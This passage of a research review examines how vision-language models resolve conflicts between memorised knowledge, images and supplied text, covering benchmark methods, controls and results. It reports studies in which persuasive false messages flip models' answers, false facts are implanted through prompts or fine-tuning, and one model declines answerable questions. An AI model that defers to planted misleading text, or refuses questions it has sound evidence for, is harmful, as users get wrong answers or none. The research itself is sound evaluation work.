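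Even with separate sets, it was sometimes hard to tell which conflict had caused an error. GPT-5 labelled the claims in three models' written reasoning, and human annotators checked a tenth of the labels. The annotators disagreed most often when a model had both misread the picture and followed the text.

A classifier trained on the models' internal vectors had similar trouble. In R1-Onevision-7B, it identified every memory-passage conflict but misclassified a quarter of the image-passage conflicts as image-memory conflicts. Its perfect score on memory-passage conflicts may be partly due to their prompts, which all share a template that the other sets do not use.

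### When the picture gives away the answer

Paraselli and colleagues point out that some of their celebrity photographs reveal the person's occupation, such as a picture of LeBron James in a basketball jersey. If the passage calls James a novelist and the model answers "basketball player", the judge records a memory answer, although the model could have inferred it from the jersey.

The choice of celebrities may have made such clues more common. The researchers gave less weight to actors and singers so that the set would include more scientists, politicians and professional athletes. They took the added photographs from the main box of each Wikipedia article, where athletes often appear in their kit.

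To check whether clues in the image had affected their explanation, Paraselli and colleagues split their internal experiments into celebrities, buildings and artworks. They reasoned that a building's country and an artwork's artist are much harder to infer without processing the main subject. Disabling the MLPs had similar effects in all three groups. Blocking attention to the passage also produced nearly identical trends across the groups in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In Gemma-3-12B, the passage seemed to suppress recall slightly for pictured celebrities, but much less than for named subjects.

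Sports clothing alone is therefore an unlikely cause, but the split does not remove visible clues. A street scene can suggest a country, and a painter's style or signature can reveal the artist. The disabled MLPs also process the image tokens, so disabling them could impair the model's ability to read a jersey as well as its ability to recall a fact.

The memory rates for artworks allow a more direct comparison, because a painting may show who made it but cannot show which country it is in now. Showing the artwork instead of naming it clearly raised the memory rate for the artist in six of the seven models, but changed the rate for the current country by only −2 to +9 percentage points. Visible style could explain part of this difference. Paraselli and colleagues favour another possible explanation, that models have memorised central facts such as the artist more strongly.

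However, visible clues cannot explain every gap. A photograph may suggest a building's period but rarely the exact year it was completed, yet Qwen2.5-VL-32B's memory rate for that year rose from 13 per cent with names to 33 per cent with pictures. To measure how much clues matter for the occupation questions, researchers could ask people who do not recognise the celebrities to guess their occupations from the photographs. If the gap between named and pictured subjects persisted for the photographs where nobody guessed correctly, visible clues would not be its cause.

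### False names for famous buildings

In MMKC-Bench, Jia and colleagues pair a picture of the Empire State Building with a description that calls it the Eiffel Tower, then ask for the building's name. To answer "Empire State Building", the model must use memorised knowledge to match the building's appearance to its name. This is a different task from recalling a fact about a subject the model has already identified.

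The model can also check the false name against the picture, which it cannot do with a false birth year. If it has memorised that the Eiffel Tower is an open iron structure, it can reject that name for a picture of a skyscraper with rows of windows. In a multiple-choice question, ruling out the false name makes the right one easier to pick.

Failing to recognise the building has the opposite effect on the score, because a model that cannot name the building may repeat "Eiffel Tower". The closed-book answer shows when this happens.

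Researchers could also make the false name harder to reject by sight. Calling the Eiffel Tower "Tokyo Tower", a lattice tower of similar shape, would leave fewer visible contradictions than calling it "the White House". If the memory rate fell sharply with the "Tokyo Tower" label, visual checking probably contributed to the original result.

### When text contradicts visible content

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested whether false text can make a model abandon a correct answer about an image. From 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, they kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages arguing for a wrong option. When a photograph showed the highest bird in flight, for example, the messages claimed that the bird was sitting. Some only repeated the claim, while others cited supposed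 visual details, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion.

After one message, average accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent. GPT-4o mini kept its correct answer in 16 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85 per cent. Models also differed in which messages changed their answers. GPT-4o kept 80 to 87 per cent of its answers against the three more elaborate message styles, but only 26 per cent when the message just asserted the wrong answer.

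These figures are weak evidence about memorised knowledge, because a model cannot have memorised whether the highest bird in a particular photograph is flying. A model that changes its answer has followed the text over what it saw in the image. Some questions in the source collection do require world knowledge, and a model may use both the image and its memory to answer those correctly. The messages also resemble a user disputing the model's answer, so the results may reflect deference to users as well as trust in written evidence.

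Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, used single sentences that read more like captions. They call the tendency of such text to override the image "multimodal contextual sycophancy". Their 998 cases are 499 odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and 499 ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and true, false and irrelevant sentences.

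The false sentence for an odd scene describes what one would normally expect, so it agrees with memory and contradicts the image, while the false sentence for an ordinary photograph contradicts both. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26 per cent without text to 8 per cent with false text on the odd scenes, and from 64 to 39 per cent on the ordinary photographs.

On the odd scenes, 92 per cent of GPT-5.1's answers agreed with the false sentence, but the sentence may not have caused them all. It supports the expected answer, so a model that ignored it and answered from memory would be counted as following it. The fall of 25 points on ordinary photographs is better evidence that text can override what the image shows. But it does not measure reliance on memory either, because a model that does not follow the sentence there could be using the image, its memory or both.

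The wording of the questions makes the odd scenes even harder to interpret. One question asks what food people usually heat in a microwave. The scoring treats "ice cream" as correct because the picture shows it, though "leftovers" would be a sensible answer. Another picture shows the northern lights over the Eiffel Tower, with a false sentence placing them over an Arctic landscape. The question asks which natural light display people associate with polar regions, so the answer is the northern lights whichever source the model uses.

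This may explain why false text lowered accuracy on the odd scenes only for GPT-5.1. The other five models did better with the false text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 9 to 52 per cent. Only the prompt with text told models to give priority to the image if the two conflicted. That instruction may have made it clearer that the question was about the picture.

Lai and Huang also tested whether it matters when the model sees the text. In one version, GPT-5.1 described the picture before receiving the false sentence, and a second call compared the description with the sentence. Accuracy on the odd scenes was 84 per cent in this version, compared with 64 per cent when the model could see the sentence while writing its description. So the text affected how the model described the picture as well as which source it chose afterwards.

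GPT-5.1's accuracy depends heavily on which model writes the false text. For 100 of the odd scenes, the researchers replaced Gemini's questions and sentences with new ones by GPT-4o. Given the picture and the false sentence together, GPT-5.1 was then 68 per cent accurate, compared with 8 per cent in the main test. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles misleading captions in general.

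### When an altered image contradicts common knowledge

Other studies leave out the passage and test whether a model follows the image or its memory. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used 500 implausible scenes and had GPT-4o write an unfinished sentence for each, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent and Gemma-3-12B close to 100. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, these probabilities fell to 17 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

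The run without a picture serves the same purpose as a closed-book answer. Ortu and colleagues dropped cases in which a model already preferred the unusual ending, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma-3-12B. With the pictures, the models still preferred the common-sense ending in only 27 and 24 per cent of cases respectively. A sentence next to a picture reads like a caption, and "sun" is the right way to finish it, so these results do not show that the models trust images too much.

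In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by asking two questions about the same recoloured object. For a blue strawberry, they ask what colour it is "here" and what colour a strawberry is "usually". With ordinary pictures, five small open models answered the "usually" question correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time. With recoloured pictures, accuracy fell to between 18 and 56 per cent, mostly because the models gave the colour in the picture instead of using the knowledge the question asked for.

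The two kinds of answer also depend on different parts of the network. Lietzow and colleagues disabled a small group of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Where a model had originally answered both questions correctly, disabling these heads changed 68 to 96 per cent of the "usually" answers to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5 per cent of the "here" answers.

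Memory can also override the image. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models' accuracy was close to zero. To test whether the models had lost the unusual detail, the researchers took the vectors for the image from the language model's final layer and trained a separate network to redraw the picture from them. They trained it only on ordinary images so that it could not learn to add extra legs on its own. Human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98 per cent of the redrawn pictures.

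The altered content was therefore still present inside models that did not use it in their answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. This is convincing as an argument that the information was not lost, but a trained network may recover the shape of five legs from vectors that do not give the language model a usable count. Some of the failure could therefore still lie in turning shapes into a number.

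The same researchers used 3,049 altered images, including the tower in the desert, to test whether models could switch between the image and memory when instructed. They told six models either to consider only the image or to ignore it, and counted an item as correct only if the model favoured the right answer under both instructions. The average was 15 per cent. Random choice would score 25 per cent and always favouring the same source would score zero, so the low average suggests that models often stuck to one source whatever the instruction. When a sentence stated the same false content, the average was 43 per cent. Models ignored the image and the sentence about equally well, but followed the sentence much more often when told to.

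When a model gives the original answer for an altered image, the cause can also be a failed edit rather than memory. In *KOALA*, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) changed the colour or shape of objects in images and found that older models still gave the original answer about 20 per cent of the time. But when people checked a sample of the edited images, the new label matched only 76 per cent of them, so some of the original answers may have been correct.

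### Controls that separate the sources

The blank image that Vo and colleagues used to screen their questions is also useful when there is a passage. Suppose a model receives a blank white image, the Tokyo passage about the Eiffel Tower and the question "Which country is this building in?" The passage names the tower, so the model may take "this building" to mean the tower and recall "France" from the name alone. If it answers "France" as often with the blank image as with the photograph, the photograph is not needed to explain the answers from memory.

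A model may refuse to answer when shown a white rectangle, because it is an unusual input. An irrelevant photograph avoids this problem, but its content, such as a Japanese street, could act as a false clue. Carragher and colleagues paired questions with randomly chosen, unedited pictures to check that their trained models were not just detecting signs of editing. In a conflict probe, using several unrelated pictures for each question would limit the effect of any one picture's content.

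Naming the subject removes visible clues, but it also removes the need for recognition and avoids the late resolution of pictured subjects. A difference between named and pictured subjects can therefore have several causes. Showing an unrelated photograph alongside the name helps to narrow them down, because the model then has an image in its context but no view of the tower. A fourth version omits the image and gives only the passage and the question with the tower's name. These imaginary results show how the versions work together:

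| Prompt, always with the Tokyo passage | Answers "France" |
|---|---:|
| Photograph of the tower and its surroundings | 60% |
| The same photograph, cropped to the tower | 48% |
| The tower's name and an unrelated photograph | 22% |
| The tower's name and no image | 20% |

The surroundings add 12 percentage points, and including any image at all adds 2. The remaining 26 points come from showing the tower instead of naming it. To interpret the second row, the researcher must check that the model still recognises the tower after cropping.

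Cropping cannot remove clues in the subject itself, such as a building's style, so the researcher can ask about a fact the picture cannot show. For example, it is better to ask when the Eiffel Tower was completed than what it is made of, or which country now holds a painting than who painted it. Such facts may also be harder for the model to recall, so the closed-book check is still necessary.

A more demanding test gives each source a different answer. An edited photograph could show the Eiffel Tower beside the pyramids while the passage places it in Tokyo. "France" would then indicate memory, "Japan" the passage and "Egypt" the image. None of Lai and Huang's conditions separates all three, because their false text either supports the memorised answer or contradicts an image that agrees with memory. The question would have to specify whether it is about the real tower or the scene in the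 picture, since "Egypt" is correct only for the scene.

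## Whether the results hold for real documents and real use

A conflict probe shows how a model responds to a false passage written by a researcher. Predicting whether the same model would use a correct document or resist a misleading web page requires a further inference. Jia and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in that inference. Because real conflicts are hard to collect, they made the items in MMKC-Bench by editing true descriptions, which they say "may cause a distribution gap" between the benchmark and real conflicts.

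### Planted passages and retrieved ones

Retrieved text is usually longer and less direct than a planted passage. In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined the texts retrieved for InfoSeek, a collection of questions about pictured subjects that can be answered from Wikipedia. These texts averaged 107 sentences, compared with three in the templates of Paraselli and colleagues. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares two synthetic sets, ConflictQA and the simpler CounterFact, with DRUID, a collection of claims and real retrieved evidence. The evidence in DRUID is longer than in either synthetic set, expresses more uncertainty and leaves more for the reader to infer.

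These differences could raise or lower the memory rate. A model could be more likely to answer from memory when given a hedged article that mentions the answer once than when given a paragraph written to persuade. But a real article fits the other facts the model has learned about the subject, as a false one never fully can, and this could make the model more likely to follow it.

The most direct evidence comes from text-only models, and it suggests that models seldom stick to a memorised answer when a real document contradicts it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues used six sets of questions and gave models real documents that corrected their wrong answers. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6 per cent of cases on average and Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2 per cent. Switching to a different wrong answer was far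 more common, occurring in about a fifth of cases.

These low rates may have causes other than realism. Kortukov and colleagues' example prompt includes an instruction to extract the answer directly from the context, and the document always contained that answer. The documents also contradicted wrong memorised answers, which may have been easier to override than the correct ones that most probes contradict.

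A conflict probe estimates a model's memory rate, but not how often conflicts arise in real use or how often the retrieved text is right when they do. Every item in a probe is meant to contradict the model, but in DRUID only 58 per cent of the evidence supporting a claim did so. Suppose a museum's app handles 1,000 questions, the retrieved text contradicts the model's memory on 100 of them, and the text is right on 80 of those. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a memory rate of 67 per cent on multiple-choice questions in MMKC-Bench. At that rate, the app would give about 54 avoidable wrong answers. At a rate of 2 per cent, it would give one or two.

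### Following a passage without believing it

A model that answers "Japan" when given the Tokyo passage may be treating the passage as true, or it may be treating the question as a reading exercise and reporting what the passage contains.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how often text-only models follow a false fact with and without naming the prompt as its source. They put the fact in a marked part of the prompt and asked the model about it. A second language model then judged whether the answer followed the fact, and whether the answer or the written reasoning named the prompt as the source. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B followed the fact in 30 per cent of responses. It attributed the fact to the prompt in nearly three-quarters of these, so only 8 per cent of all responses followed the fact without naming its source.

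Conflict probes with answers of only a few words would not show this distinction, and all 30 per cent would count as passage answers.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activity into the words it points towards, and measured how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. In the untrained Qwen3-8B, these words were well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. They almost disappeared after the researchers trained the model on documents that treated that fact as true. Because the untrained model often rejected the false facts, the researchers took its readings on text that the trained model had written. That text could itself provoke disbelief, but readings from the prompt alone were similar.

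The difference between belief and compliance shows when someone challenges the answer. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each. The prompted model often applied the false facts in related tasks. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, one task was to write code for a smart oven. But the model often abandoned the false facts when a second model argued against them, or when the researchers told it to rely on common sense and first principles. Its internal representations of the false facts also differed from those of genuine knowledge.

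A passage rate may therefore predict how a model uses a document in an unchallenged task better than it predicts what the model tells a user who asks "Are you sure?" This difference does little to reduce the risk when a system acts on its own. If the system sets an oven to a wrong temperature given in a document, the cake will burn whether or not the model believes the temperature is right.

When a model answers from memory, it may have recognised the passage's claim as false and rejected it. Jia and colleagues publish an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro does this with a false name in its written reasoning. An example selected for publication does not show how often this happens, and written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer. If models do reject obvious errors, tests on famous subjects could overstate how well they resist ordinary ones, because a wrong location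 for the Eiffel Tower is much easier to spot than an outdated opening time.

A researcher could check that the model can report what the passage says, and also ask it where the tower is in reality. A model that answers "Japan" to the unqualified question but "France" when asked about reality has followed the passage without treating it as true.

### Which answer is the right one

Neither "France" nor "Japan" is the right response to the Tokyo passage until someone specifies what the answer is for.

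| Purpose of the question | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| To find out what a document claims | Japan |
| To continue a story in which Tokyo has bought the tower | Japan |
| To learn where the tower is, after a search has returned a page that anyone can edit | France, with a warning about the page |
| To learn where the tower is, after a real and recent move | Japan |

In the last two cases the model might receive identical text. It could choose correctly only by judging the source, the date or the plausibility of the claim, and a short planted passage usually contains little evidence for that judgement.

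MMKC-Bench does not specify what the models are to be used for, so the interpretation of its results shifts. When Jia and colleagues discuss retrieval, they treat reliance on memory as a weakness and want models to make better use of external evidence. When the same models follow false birth years, the researchers describe them as easily misled and the behaviour as a danger to safety. All the conflicting passages are false, so a developer who made the models rely more on the passages would also make them easier to mislead.

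The remedy is to state the expected behaviour in the prompt as well as in the paper. If the instruction is "Answer from the document, even if you think it is wrong", the answer "France" is clearly a failure. Without such an instruction, the memory rate measures the model's default behaviour, which is still useful to know because people who upload a document rarely say how far to trust it.

### True passages and failed searches

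Some studies measure reliance on memory using true passages instead of planted falsehoods. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, An, Nie and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B true passages with multiple-choice questions from InfoSeek. Its accuracy rose from 39 per cent without a passage to 66 per cent with one, although the passages were sufficient for a perfect score. Of the answers that matched either memory or the passage, 46.9 per cent matched memory, a figure called the memorisation ratio. A true passage conflicts with memory only when the memorised answer is wrong, so if the ratio covers just those questions, the model kept its own mistake almost as often as it accepted the correction.

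The figures of Kortukov and colleagues imply a ratio of only 2 per cent for Llama2-7B, a text-only model of the same size and period. There too, the text was real and the model's answers were wrong. But LLaVA-1.5-7B also had to link a photograph to the text, and its own wrong answer was among the options. An and colleagues attribute its high ratio to a persistent tendency to rely on memory. The ratio may instead be partly due to a failure to connect the pictured subject with the passage, since the model had trouble even recalling facts about subjects it had recognised.

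The quality of the evidence also seems to have had little effect on the model's answers. In another test, An and colleagues supplied the passages that a search had ranked first and second. The first contained the right knowledge for 58 per cent of questions and the second for only 11 per cent. Yet the model followed the second slightly more often, in 47 per cent of the answers that matched either source, compared with 44 per cent for the first.

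Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, look instead at what happens when a search fails. They assume that a model that still answers correctly has probably used its memory. Their questions come from WebQA, which labels the images that support each answer. The first of their two indirect measures, the Unsupported Correctness Rate (UCR), is

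$$\text{UCR} = \frac{\text{failed searches followed by a correct answer}}{\text{all failed searches}}$$

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it failed to find the labelled ones for 401 questions but answered 104 of these correctly, a UCR of 26 per cent. The second measure, the Parametric Proxy Rate (PPR), compares a model's accuracy with the wrong sources and with the right ones:

$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random wrong sources}}{\text{accuracy with the labelled sources}}$$

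A PPR of 1 would mean the right sources made no difference. The table gives both measures as percentages. UniVL-DR is a retrieval model that finds most of the labelled sources, and MH-VoLTA is a smaller model that the researchers built and trained for WebQA.

| Model | UCR, random wrong sources | UCR, sources from UniVL-DR | PPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen2 | 26 | 44 | 53 |
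| Qwen2, trained further on WebQA | 45 | 52 | 77 |
| MH-VoLTA | 60 | 62 | 82 |

Both UCR columns count only failed searches, so a better retriever should not raise the rate if the UCR measures memory alone. Yet the rate rises for every model with the better retriever, and more than doubles for GPT-4o. Carragher and colleagues attribute this to faulty labels, because many sources labelled irrelevant contain enough evidence to answer the question. For example, if the source labelled relevant is one photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a good retriever may return another that shows the same detail. The model answers from that photograph, but the UCR counts the answer as memory. The same fault can inflate the PPR, since some of the randomly chosen wrong sources may also contain the answer.

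Guessing can also account for some correct answers. About 62 per cent of the WebQA questions in the researchers' count by category have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guessed on those and got the rest wrong would be right about 31 per cent of the time. Further training on WebQA may teach a model to guess in the expected format as well as to memorise facts. The PPR also depends on how well a model uses the right sources. Suppose two models both answer correctly 15 per cent of the time with the wrong sources. If the right sources raise one to 60 per cent and the other only to 30, their PPRs will be 25 and 50 per cent.

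Retrieved text can also override correct memorised knowledge. Hong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without retrieval on 10,000 InfoSeek questions. Retrieval raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, but the model then got wrong 10.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly from memory alone. If it had answered 2,000 questions correctly without retrieval, it would have lost about 210 of those answers and gained about 1,890 others. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the system gets worse for some users.

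Hong and colleagues attribute the lost answers to conflicts between the model's memory and the retrieved text. Some of these losses may have other causes, such as the length of the text or chance variation between runs. Asking the same questions twice without retrieval would show how many correct answers the model loses by chance.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes neither memory nor the retrieved text can support an answer, and the model should decline. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) built VLM-DeflectionBench to test this in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Its 2,775 items come from six existing collections, including InfoSeek and WebQA. Each item is presented under four evidence conditions, and the ideal behaviour is stated for each condition. Some conditions include distractors, which are sources that should not support the answer. To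 avoid the labelling problem in WebQA, the researchers removed any distractor that let at least one of four screening models answer correctly.

GPT-4o scores each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A human rater agreed with it on about 93 per cent of 400 replies. The paper reports tests of 20 models, although its main table lists 19. The results below give the percentages of correct, declined and incorrect replies for three of these models.

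| Evidence supplied | Ideal behaviour | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Decline | 23.7 / 1.5 / 74.8 | 6.7 / 65.0 / 28.3 | 3.2 / 4.5 / 92.3 |
| Right sources | Answer correctly | 73.1 / 14.3 / 12.6 | 49.1 / 41.7 / 9.2 | 61.0 / 5.1 / 33.9 |
| Right sources and two distractors | Answer correctly | 59.5 / 15.0 / 25.5 | 32.1 / 59.4 / 8.5 | 45.2 / 5.3 / 49.5 |
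| Distractors only | Decline | 4.1 / 61.2 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 88.3 / 11.1 | 2.4 / 13.7 / 83.9 |

Claude Opus 4 usually declined to answer when it had only distractors, but it also declined 42 per cent of the time when it had exactly the right sources. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rarely declined. These rates depend partly on how strongly the prompt encourages caution.

Whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 did better with mixed sources depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 scores $59.5 - 25.5c$ and Claude Opus 4 scores $32.1 - 8.5c$. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice when $c$ is below about 1.6, and Claude Opus 4 is better when $c$ is higher.

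GPT-5 answered 23.7 per cent of the questions correctly without evidence, but only 4.1 per cent when given distractors alone. It therefore stopped giving the right answer on at least 19.6 per cent of the questions. Declining to answer these questions is correct for a system that must answer only from its documents, but a user who just wanted the answer would have been better off without the search.

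The main limitation for studying memory is that the score does not distinguish mistakes by source. Moratelli and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether the model copied it from a distractor, recalled it or made it up. A conflict probe can separate copied answers from recalled ones because it records the model's answer from memory in advance.

### Questions that go out of date

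A test of whether models use retrieved evidence becomes less informative once they can answer the questions without it. Moratelli and colleagues therefore keep a question only if four open models (Gemma3-27B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and VL-Rethinker-72B) all answer it incorrectly without evidence. This step and later quality checks cut the pool from about 45,900 questions to 2,775. As models improve, researchers can repeat the process with stronger screening models and publish a new version.

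When the first version appeared in April 2026, GPT-5 could already answer 23.7 per cent of its questions unaided and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.0 per cent. Moratelli and colleagues suspect that the source datasets were in these models' training data, though the models may just know more. A small part of these scores may be luck, since the four models used to screen the questions answered 3 to 5 per cent correctly in the main test after failing all of them during filtering. Adding GPT-5 to the screening models would remove roughly 700 more questions, including the few it declined to answer.

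Each round of filtering produces a version whose scores are not directly comparable with those of other versions. It also increases the share of questions that every model fails, some of which may be obscure or have a wrong answer on record. The rule also removes a question if any screening model declines to answer it. This favours questions on which these models guess, which may be one reason they answered 88 to 94 per cent of the final set incorrectly when they had no evidence.

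Conflict probes age differently, because they need questions that the model can answer unaided. A model that knows more facts gives researchers more usable items, provided they repeat the closed-book check for each model. The passages, however, can go out of date. A false statement about which country holds a painting becomes true if the painting moves there. If a newer model has learned of the move, the passage agrees with its memory and the item no longer tests a conflict. Facts that cannot change, such as the year a building was completed, avoid this problem. For other facts, researchers need to record when they checked each one and check it again before every new round of tests.
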